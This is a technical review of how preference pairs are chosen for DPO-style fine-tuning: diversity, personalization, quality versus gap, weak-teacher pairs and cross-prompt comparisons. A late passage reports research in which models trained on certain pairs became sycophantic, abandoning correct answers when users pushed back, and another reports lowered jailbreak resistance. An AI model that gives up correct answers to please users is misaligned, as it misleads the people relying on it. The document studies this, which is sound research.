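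Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a person, giving a first name, a city of birth and a job in a fixed format. Before training, more than a tenth of the people it invented were named Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 people from each version of the model and counted the distinct names, cities and jobs, each as a share of the valid outputs. The average of the three shares was 24.1% before training and 8.5% after standard DPO with new pairs at every step. DivPO with word frequency raised it to 54.1%, with nearly all outputs still in the right format. Every valid output had the same score, so DivPO mostly paired rare valid people with common valid ones.

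When quality varied, there was more of a trade-off between variety and quality. Asked for five words that might appear in a story with a given title, a DivPO model with ρ at 30% used 74.6% more distinct words than a DPO model, but its reward score was 6.4% lower. It still had more variety and a higher reward score than the original model. In whole-paragraph stories written from those words, raising ρ to 50% increased variety further but brought quality below the original model's.

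DivPO's probability-based version rejects the bad responses that the model is most likely to write. Cai and colleagues found that rejecting these was less useful for programming than rejecting improbable ones, so a rule that increases variety may reduce accuracy on other tasks.

### Pairing for individual users

A response that most people like may not suit a particular user. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) aim to raise a user-specific score *q*, such as how closely a response resembles what that user wrote. They compare the direction in which the model's parameters should move to raise the average *q* with the direction in which DPO would move them for a given pair. The dot product of the two estimates how much a small DPO step on that pair would raise the average *q*.

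Calculating it exactly for every pair would be too expensive. Jin and colleagues assume that the log-probability gradients of different responses are nearly at right angles and about equally long. After some further simplification, the estimated benefit is proportional to

$$\sigma(-\hat z)\,(q_w-q_l)$$

where *ẑ* is the pair's margin under an earlier or auxiliary version of the model. As in the DPO gradient, the factor σ(−*ẑ*) shrinks for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A pair with a gap of 0.30 and a margin of 2 scores 0.036, while one with a gap of only 0.10 and a margin of −1 scores 0.073, so the rule prefers the second.

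The proof makes the strong assumption that the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses are orthogonal. If they were, a small step on a pair would always make the chosen response more probable, and the displacement that Razin and colleagues observed on single prompts could not happen. Jin and colleagues give a version of the proof that allows limited overlap between the gradients.

At the start of training every margin is zero, so the rule picks the pair with the largest gap in *q*. This again pairs the best response with the worst, but ranks them by a personal score instead of a general one. The experiments tested both versions on Llama 2 7B, with ten candidates per prompt. The score was ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a response shares with the user's own text. The table gives ROUGE-1, which counts single words, on test prompts.

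| Training pairs | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Amazon books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| User's text against a random sample | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| Highest against lowest implicit reward | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| Largest gap in *q* | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| Largest gap, adjusted for margin | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

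Most of the improvement came from scoring candidates against the user's own writing. Adjusting for the margin helped noticeably only on headlines. The comparison favours the new rules because ROUGE was used both to select the pairs and to measure the results. On METEOR, a related measure of overlap not used in the selection, models trained with the new rules still did best on the first three tasks, but on Amazon books they scored below the model trained to prefer the user's text to a random sample.

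## Does the quality of the chosen response matter more than the gap?

Pairing the best of many samples with a poor one raises the quality of the chosen response and widens the quality gap. Two papers from 2025 examined which of these matters more, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Geng, Ivison and colleagues, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a gap can improve a model even when the chosen responses are no better than the model's own. Both groups trained the same model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open version of Llama 3.1.

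### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues gathered five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained a model with DPO on different pairings of these responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two sets of prompts. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

| Chosen over rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
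|---|---|---|
| Low over worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |
| Medium over worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| High over worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Best over worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best over low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best over medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best over high | 33.6% | 19.6% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best quality raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst quality raised it by 2.9 points.

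Improving the chosen response while keeping the same rejected one also widens the gap, so the first four rows don't separate the two effects. A better clue is that "best over high" did better than "high over worst" on both sets of prompts, although its two responses are only one rank apart.

Pan and colleagues then built UltraFeedback datasets that control the two factors separately. Each group of three rows in the table has a dataset with good chosen responses, one with the same chosen responses but different rejected ones, and one with worse chosen responses but almost the same gap as the first.

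| Chosen responses | Average chosen score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| The same, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Worse, similar gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Good | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| The same, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Worse, similar gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

With similar gaps, better chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points. With identical chosen responses, a larger gap added only 1.4 and 0.8.

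However, even the smallest of these gaps is fairly large. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.34 means the chosen response would win about 79% of comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that a very large gap is little better than a fairly large one, but it didn't test gaps near zero.

*AIR* (2025) compared pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 with pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, controlling for the distribution of gaps. The pairs with the higher-scoring chosen responses gave results 9.35 points better overall and 17.1 points better on Arena-Hard. Xiao and colleagues also found that a higher-scoring chosen response helped, as long as the rejected response was suitable.

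*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 pairs, with gaps of one point, two points, and three or more. Larger gaps gave better results, which the paper attributes partly to fewer wrong labels. If that explanation is right, widening the gap should stop helping once nearly all the labels are right.

### Learning from weaker models

Geng and colleagues first filtered UltraFeedback to keep only responses from models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. SFT on the chosen responses lowered that model's average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5.

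In a more tightly controlled test of the idea, a response was considered better if it had more bold headings. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
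| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

The model usually wrote more than three headings, so training it to imitate responses with three reduced the number. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two increased the number to 81, far more than in either example, and almost every word became a heading. This is good evidence that DPO can learn a direction from a pair instead of copying the chosen response. It also shows that DPO can move the model further in that direction than anyone would want.

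The models that write the two responses can also differ in general ability. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. From the same baseline, SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

The main experiment used Tülu 3 8B SFT and about 265,000 prompts. The larger of two small models wrote every chosen response and the smaller wrote every rejected one, with no judge. The baseline was the official Tülu 3 preference data, which uses responses from a pool that includes 70-billion-parameter models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o. Generating responses with the 3B model took about 6% of the computation. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

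| Training data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

The best result comes from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is weak only in some respects. Its average score is about the same as Tülu's, but it scored 63.1 on MATH, twice Tülu's 31.2, so part of the improvement could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The 1.5B model gives cleaner evidence because it solved only 66.2% of GSM8K, compared with Tülu's 76.0%, yet training on its pairs raised Tülu's score to 79.8%.

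Labelling pairs by model size was a reasonable substitute for using a judge. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels in the 3B-over-1.5B data, and replacing them with GPT-4o's labels lowered the average score from 63.4 to 62.9. The recipe also raised the average score of another student, OLMo 2 7B SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's official preference data.

Geng and colleagues then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses had less effect. Once they came from a model about as good as Tülu, a stronger model hardly helped. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than Tülu, gave a smaller improvement than the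 gap would predict.

Tülu ended up worse than before DPO when the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones, even though all three models were stronger than Tülu and the average gap was positive. Training made both the chosen and the rejected responses less probable. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when the responses are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

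### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues proved that such improvement is possible in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each input is a random point in *d*-dimensional space. A model is a direction in that space, and it labels an input 1 if the input is less than 90° from that direction, and 0 otherwise. The correct labels come from an ideal direction, θ*, and a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*. A model with 80% accuracy is 36° from θ*, one with 70% is 54° away, and one with 60% is 72° away.

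Suppose the 80% model is the student, and it learns to prefer the 70% model's labels over the 60% model's. If the two teachers agree on an input, the pair has no effect. If they disagree, the student's direction moves towards the input or away from it, depending on which label the better teacher gave. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

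where θ_c is the better teacher and θ_r the worse one. The part of this movement that points along θ* is cos 54° − cos 72°, or about 0.28. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one, even if both are worse than the student.

The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors. These do the most damage when they reinforce the student's existing errors, which rarely happens because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. For the accuracies in this example, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs can improve the student when *d* is above 2,000.

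The improvement can be tiny. If the three models' errors are exactly at right angles, the student in this example reaches at most about 80.2% accuracy. If training continues indefinitely, the student's direction approaches the difference between the teachers' directions, and the student's accuracy falls to about 57%, worse than either teacher's. The proof therefore holds only if training stops in time. It also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model and no multiplier that shrinks as the margin grows. It explains why learning from weak teachers is possible, but not why the gains in the language model experiments were so large.

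### What DPO would learn from unlimited data

Pan and colleagues' formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss helps explain both sets of results. As before, the chosen response comes from π_w and the rejected one independently from π_l. The implicit reward of a response *y* is *u*(*y*). The formula then follows in three steps.

1. Take any two responses, *a* and *b*. The data contain *a* chosen over *b* with probability π_w(*a*)π_l(*b*), and *b* chosen over *a* with probability π_w(*b*)π_l(*a*).
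2. The loss on these comparisons is lowest when the implicit rewards predict the actual odds that *a* wins. This requires

$$u(a)-u(b)=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}=\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

3. Setting *u*(*y*) to log(π_w(*y*)/π_l(*y*)), plus any constant, meets this requirement for every pair of responses at once. No policy can have a lower loss.

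Since *u*(*y*) is β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)), solving for π gives the formula:

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on how much more often the response is chosen than rejected. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β = 1:

| Answer | Reference | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen ÷ rejected | Reference × ratio | Policy after DPO |
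|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Best | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The chosen responses are worse than the reference model's own, since they include the best answer less often and the worst answer more often. SFT on them would make the model worse. DPO makes the model's responses better than both the chosen responses and the reference model's, because the best answer is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues observed this effect.

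The same formula gives the result that Pan and colleagues emphasise when the reference model writes the rejected responses, as in SPIN, and β = 1. The trained policy then copies the chosen distribution, so in this example it would give the best answer only 40% of the time. The quality of the chosen responses strictly limits the policy in that case, but not in general. Pan and colleagues wrote that it is unreasonable to expect responses much better than the chosen ones, but their own formula allows it.

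The formula also shows why the average gap is an incomplete measure. If the three answers score 1, 2 and 3, the chosen responses average 2.1 and the rejected ones 1.7. Changing the probabilities of the rejected responses to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers their average to 1.5 and widens the gap from 0.4 to 0.6. But the middle answer is then three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and the trained policy gives the best answer only 50% of the time, down from 70%. Its average score drops from 2.62 to 2.46.

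Real training differs from this ideal. With β = 0.1, the policy in the original example would give the best answer more than 99.9% of the time, but developers stop training long before that point. The formula also holds only with enough data to estimate the ratio for every response. In the headings experiment, no training response had 81 headings, so the ratio for such a response is zero divided by zero. The model still wrote responses with 81 headings because a neural network generalises from its training responses.

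The formula does not predict the harm from pairing the 72B model with the 32B one either. If two models write similar responses, the ratio is close to 1 and the policy should hardly change. Both responses became less probable, which suggests a problem with the training process of the kind that Razin and colleagues studied. The formula also assumes independence, which is reasonable when two models answer separately and size determines the label, but not when a judge picks the best and worst from the same few samples.

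### Scaling the chosen model in reasoning tasks

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the work to models that reason at length before answering. They trained Nemotron-8B on up to 16,500 mathematical problems. One dataset paired correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Another used solutions from a 7B model, s1-7B, as the chosen responses and those from its 3B counterpart as the rejected ones, without checking any answers. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved Nemotron, while SFT on s1-7B's made it worse, but DPO on either dataset improved it by a similar amount.

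They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and used progressively stronger models, with up to 49 billion parameters, to write the chosen ones. Scores in mathematics hardly changed, but scores in science and programming rose steadily. A judge rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether each step followed from the last. On that measure, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with the 49B model.

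Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the growing gap, but their design can't establish this because the chosen responses also got better as the gap widened. The results fit Pan and colleagues' explanation equally well. They also show that the benefit can depend on the subject. A model may gain little in a subject it already knows well, even when the pairs come from that subject, and gain more in others.

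Lee and colleagues also took all the responses from Nemotron-4B and varied whether each final answer was right. Before DPO, the 8B model scored about 71.1% in mathematics. Training on pairs that preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one gave the best result, 73.0%, and pairs with two incorrect answers gave the worst, 71.9%. Even preferring incorrect answers to correct ones gave a small improvement. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns concerns the quality of the reasoning. But wrong answers would not usually have better reasoning than right ones, so some of the improvement may come from the training itself, regardless of which response is better. Pairs with no difference in quality, like the three-over-three headings pairs, would have helped to check this.

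Choosing pairs by the size of the gap reduced the amount of data needed. When the chosen responses came from s1-32B and the rejected ones from s1-3B, 5,000 pairs selected for a large gap did about as well as all 16,500. Selecting pairs by how well the steps followed from one another was the most consistently effective method.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the use of high-contrast pairs at larger scale, in a family of open models trained with SFT, then DPO on these pairs, then reinforcement learning. In the 32B reasoning model, the DPO stage raised accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 66.2% to 70.7%, but lowered the IFEval score from 83.9% to 80.6%. According to the RLHF Book slides *from research to practice*, the developers ended up using pairs labelled by model size alongside judge-labelled ones. For the judge-labelled pairs, they deliberately included weak models in the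 pool and used the worst response as the rejected one.

### Differences that aren't about quality

A larger model's responses differ from a smaller model's in more than quality, and DPO can learn any consistent difference. In safety tests by Geng and colleagues, training on the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs lowered Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. The 3B model was itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 compared with 71.1, and Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu learned this difference from the pairs. The prompts may also have contributed, since training on the official Tülu 3 data, which has the same prompts, lowered the score to 79.1.

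Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the ratio idea more directly in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it. Qwen3-32B did this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When they trained the 7B version of Olmo 3 to prefer the larger model's responses over the smaller one's, Olmo's rate rose from about 12% to 35%. When they reversed the labels, it fell to 0.6%.

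The formula suggests that the student's behaviour should depend on the ratio of the two teachers' rates, not only on the chosen teacher's rate. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on different pairs of teachers and found that the log of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

The student was not simply imitating examples in the data. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and the researchers found no case of a model giving in to a user's mistaken correction. Chosen responses were also no more likely than rejected ones to agree with the user. The teachers must differ in subtler ways that correlate with sycophancy, and the student generalises from them. The ratio of the sycophancy rates is only a proxy for those differences, so the strong correlation is more surprising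 than the formula alone would suggest.

Pairs from two fixed models can also fail to improve general ability. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took a dataset of judge-labelled responses from many models and replaced every pair with responses from a larger and a smaller model of the same family. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo 2 1B by 4.8 points, while training on the single-family pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. Six other student models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better when trained on the original data.

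Curci and colleagues blame stylistic habits. If, for example, 90% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones contain bold text, then bold text alone predicts the label correctly in ½ + ½(0.9 − 0.3), or 80%, of pairs. With many models in the pool, the one that uses bold text more often sometimes supplies the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so bold text predicts the label less well. In two of the single-family datasets, a simple classifier given only formatting could separate chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K problems with scores of 83% and 100%, where 50% is chance.

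A test of this explanation used responses from nine models, with benchmark scores instead of a judge determining which model's response to prefer. Three of the four students trained this way did better than with the average single pair, though by less than one and a half points, and the results remained well below those from the original data. Mixing models therefore accounts for part of the difference, and the judge's labels may account for much of the rest.

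These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' success with OLMo 2 7B. Length may be one reason. In their best dataset, the rejected responses were slightly longer on average, so the student couldn't learn that longer is better. In the Qwen3 pairs that Curci and colleagues used, the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time. But their OLMo pairs, which barely differed in length, also did poorly. The students were also mostly smaller or older models, which may be more easily misled.

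Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, had better results with a recent student, Qwen3-8B. They trained it in reasoning on pairs from three model families, all weaker than the student. The best single family raised its average by 4.7 points. Training on all three sets together did worse, but training a separate small set of added weights on each and then merging them raised the average by 6.8 points. The benefit of adding sources evidently depends on how the training combines them.

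### How the two findings fit together

The experiments of Pan and Geng overlap less than their conclusions suggest. Pan and colleagues seem to have varied the gap mainly in the range where widening it no longer helps. Their smallest gap corresponds to a win rate of about 79% for the chosen response. In Geng and colleagues' 3B-over-1.5B data, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 80.5% of the time, and widening the gap beyond that point brought no further gain. The comparison is rough because the two measures come from different judges. Geng and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen response mostly among models at least as good as the student, and the one much weaker model they tried did give a smaller gain.

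Differences in benchmarks explain much of the remaining disagreement. In Pan and colleagues' controlled comparison, better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval, but only 0.7 to 3.1 points on GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, so an effect confined mostly to open-ended chat would barely change the average. Their AlpacaEval results varied much more than their averages. The three weak datasets gave win rates of 15.8%, 24.9% and 36.1%, while the averages ranged only from 59.3 to 63.4.

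The highest of those win rates is close to the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues got from their best-over-worst pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, scored only 17.8%. Tülu scored 12.2% before preference training, so the chosen responses were not weak by this measure, but Tülu ended up far ahead of Qwen. Both the quality of the chosen responses and their contrast with the rejected ones probably contributed to Tülu's improvement.

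The evidence therefore supports setting a minimum for both quality and gap rather than ranking one above the other. The gap should be clear enough for the labels to be mostly right, and the chosen responses should not be much worse than the student's own. Once both requirements are met, better chosen responses still help in open-ended chat, while a wider gap adds little. These findings apply mainly to students of about 8 billion parameters, the size used in both papers. However, according to the later work, two datasets can meet both requirements and still teach different things, because average scores don't show which habits distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

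## Can responses to different prompts be paired?

In standard DPO, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, because the term β log *Z*(*x*) cancels from the margin only when the prompts match. Some useful data don't come in such pairs. For example, a chatbot's users may rate single answers as good or bad without seeing a second answer to the same question. Even when every prompt has a pair, DPO leaves many possible comparisons unused. Eight pairs contain eight chosen and eight rejected responses, which could form 64 comparisons, but DPO makes only eight.

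*Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares every chosen response in a batch with every rejected one. The method (RPO) is based on the idea that people learn from mistakes on similar questions as well as on the same question.

### How RPO weights the comparisons

RPO arranges the comparisons in a table, with a row for each chosen response and a column for each rejected one. The diagonal holds the same-prompt pairs, which are all that DPO uses. If the data contain no pairs, the table has no such diagonal and needn't be square. Each batch goes through four steps:

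1. Calculate DPO's log-ratio *h* for each response, given the response's own prompt.
2. In each cell, subtract the rejected response's log-ratio from the chosen one's and multiply by β. This gives a margin, as in DPO.
3. Use a small separate model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance *d* between two prompts is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so identical prompts have a distance of 0.
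4. Turn the distances in each row into weights that add up to one:

$$\omega_{ij}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-d_{ik}/\tau)}$$

A small τ concentrates the weight on closely related prompts, and a large one spreads it evenly. With *M* chosen and *N* rejected responses in the batch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=-\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(\omega_{ij}\,\beta\,(h_{w,i}-h_{l,j})\right)$$

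Suppose a batch contains the prompts "Explain photosynthesis", "Why do plants need sunlight?" and "Suggest a name for my cat". Let the first two have a cosine similarity of 0.7, and let each have a similarity of 0.1 to the third. With τ = 0.5, the setting Yin and colleagues used for paired data, the weights are:

| Chosen response to | Rejected, photosynthesis | Rejected, sunlight | Rejected, cat |
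|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Sunlight | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Cat | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

Yin and colleagues call *d* a distance but define it as the cosine of the two embeddings, which is normally a similarity, with a value of 1 for identical prompts. Taken literally, the formula would favour unrelated prompts, and the weights in the first row would be 0.11, 0.21 and 0.68. The code in their appendix uses one minus the similarity, as in the steps above.

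They also tried two simpler schemes. Uniform weighting gives every cell in a row the same weight, 1/*N*. Diagonal emphasis gives the same-prompt pair a fixed weight α and divides the rest equally among the other cells.

### What the extra comparisons change

Yin and colleagues explain RPO by saying that a poor answer to the sunlight question is also a poor answer to the photosynthesis question. The loss doesn't implement this directly, because each response keeps its own prompt and no term lowers the probability of the poor sunlight answer as a reply to the photosynthesis prompt. Cai and colleagues did change the prompt in their control, which moved failing programs to other problems. Both responses in each pair then had the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) still cancelled.

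RPO's first training step points in nearly the same direction as DPO's. Every margin is zero at the start, so the sigmoid factor is 1/2 in every cell. The push towards each chosen response is then proportional to the sum of its row, which is one, and the push away from each rejected response is proportional to the sum of its column. In the example, the columns sum to about 1.03, 1.03 and 0.94. With uniform weights on paired data, the two directions are identical.

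DPO and RPO diverge once training has changed the log-ratios. Suppose the log-ratios are −1 and −4 for the chosen and rejected responses to one prompt, and +2 and −1 for those to another. DPO treats the two pairs alike because both have a gap of 3. RPO also compares the first chosen response with the second rejected one, finds a gap of 0, and pushes harder to widen that gap. RPO can therefore counteract likelihood displacement that affects some prompts more than others. But if all four log-ratios fell by the same amount, neither loss would change.

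### The *Z*(*x*) that no longer cancels

RPO requires implicit rewards to be comparable across prompts, but DPO's derivation does not ensure this. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to one prompt makes no difference to DPO. However, it does change how those rewards compare with the rewards of responses to other prompts.

The following example has two prompts, each with two possible answers, and β = 1. The reference model usually answers the easy prompt well and the hard one badly. The last two columns show the best policy's probabilities and its implicit rewards without the *Z* term.

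| Prompt | Answer | True reward | Reference | Best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Good | 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.065 |
| Easy | Bad | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.935 |
| Hard | Good | 1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.841 |
| Hard | Bad | 0 | 0.90 | 0.77 | −0.159 |

Each good answer has a true reward one point higher than each bad one, so every margin should be 1. Both same-prompt margins are 1, but the margin between the good answer to the easy prompt and the bad answer to the hard prompt is only 0.224, and the margin between the good answer to the hard prompt and the bad answer to the easy prompt is 1.776. Both are wrong by 0.776, the difference between the two prompts' log *Z*. The good answer to the easy prompt has a low implicit reward because its probability was already 0.90 and had little room to rise.

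Yin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give two reasons for ignoring it. Similar prompts should have similar values of *Z*, and when prompts differ, the small weight reduces the effect of the error. (Their derivation prints *Z* where log *Z* should appear, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

The first reason is plausible but may not hold. *Z* depends on how well the reference model already answers a prompt, whereas the embedding mostly captures the prompt's topic. Two multiplication problems, one with two-digit numbers and one with eight-digit numbers, may have very similar embeddings but very different values of *Z*.

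The second reason is weaker because the weight multiplies the whole margin, so it shrinks the useful part of a comparison along with the error. The weights in a row also have to add up to one, even if the batch contains no related prompt. In a batch of eight prompts that all have a similarity of 0.1 to one another, with τ = 0.5, each unrelated prompt gets a weight of about 0.08, but the seven together get 54% of the row's weight. If the data are unpaired and no prompt in the batch is related, the unrelated prompts get all of the weight.

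Some methods for training vision-language models, which answer questions about images, take one response and train the model to give it a higher implicit reward with the correct image than with a wrong one. The image is part of the prompt, so *Z* differs between the two. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) showed that leaving out the *Z* terms changes only the multiplier of a pair's gradient, not its direction. In the example above, the multiplier for the comparison with a margin of 0.224 would be 0.44 instead of the correct 0.27. Leaving out the terms therefore changes how much a comparison affects training and when that effect becomes small.

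*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of training, which contrasts one response under two images, with ordinary DPO, which contrasts two responses under one image. Training across images scored 1.97 points lower when the wrong image was newly generated, and 0.56 points lower when it was a lightly edited copy of the correct image. This fits the assumption that similar prompts have similar values of *Z*. But because the two methods also contrast different things, *Z* may not explain the whole difference in score. The paper's own method avoids the problem by putting both images in a single prompt and stating which one the answer should describe.

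Another solution is to estimate *Z*(*x*). This term also remains when training uses single responses with scores, and according to *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024), the model then has to learn it explicitly. Yin and colleagues suggest that a neural network could estimate it for RPO.

Cancelling *Z*(*x*) also has a drawback. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that it removes any incentive to keep total probability well calibrated, and that this helps explain likelihood displacement. In its example, the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.4 and answers B and C 0.3 each, and the data contain only a preference for B over A. Probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30 for A, B and C would satisfy the preference and leave C unchanged. Probabilities of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.72 give exactly the same DPO loss, even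 though B has become less likely and most of the probability has moved to C, which nobody judged.

### Results for RPO

Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and GPT-4 judged the models' answers against the chosen responses in the test set. On Mistral 7B, DPO had a win rate of 72.26%. Comparing responses across arbitrary prompts didn't improve on this, with win rates of 68.36% for uniform weights and 69.92% for diagonal emphasis (α = 0.8). Embedding weights raised the win rate to 78.52% with paired data.

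For the unpaired version, they separated the chosen and rejected responses and shuffled them, so a batch would rarely contain both responses to a prompt. They also tested KTO, a method for single responses labelled good or bad (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The last two columns of the table are for Mistral 7B. The AlpacaEval 2 results come from the model trained on Anthropic's data.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Summaries | AlpacaEval 2 |
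|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.67% | 63.28% | 72.26% | 48.83% | 30.84% |
| KTO | 67.78% | 71.48% | 61.13% | 39.45% | 15.06% |
| RPO, unpaired | 61.33% | 70.31% | 75.00% | 50.39% | 31.24% |
| RPO, paired | 68.75% | 72.66% | 78.52% | 50.00% | 38.88% |

Paired RPO beat DPO in every column. Unpaired RPO did worse than DPO on Llama 2 7B. It also did worse than KTO, the natural alternative when no pairs are available, on both Llama models, but far better than KTO on Mistral. KTO may have been at a disadvantage, because Yin and colleagues list a single learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for their experiments, and Ethayarajh and colleagues, who invented KTO, recommend starting it at ten times that. But they too mostly compared the methods at DPO's learning rate, and they got much better results with KTO.

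The differences are small for the size of the test. Each win rate on Anthropic's data comes from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of nearly three percentage points, and paired RPO's lead over DPO on Mistral amounts to 16 prompts. That lead was 6.3 points when the models always chose the most probable token, but only 1.8 points at a sampling temperature of 0.3 and 2.7 points at 0.7. Yin and colleagues report no repeated training runs. On Llama 2 7B, they tried nine combinations of embedding model and τ, and all nine beat DPO, by between 1.6 and 5.1 points. This makes it less likely that RPO's lead came from a lucky training run, but all nine share one DPO baseline, and the figure in the table is the best of the nine.

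RPO's win rate on Mistral rose with the number of prompts per GPU, from 71.48% with two to about 74.6% with four or six and 78.52% with eight. RPO builds a separate table on each GPU, so more prompts give it more comparisons, and Yin and colleagues attribute the rise to this. But they report DPO only with eight prompts per GPU, so part of the rise could come from batch size itself.

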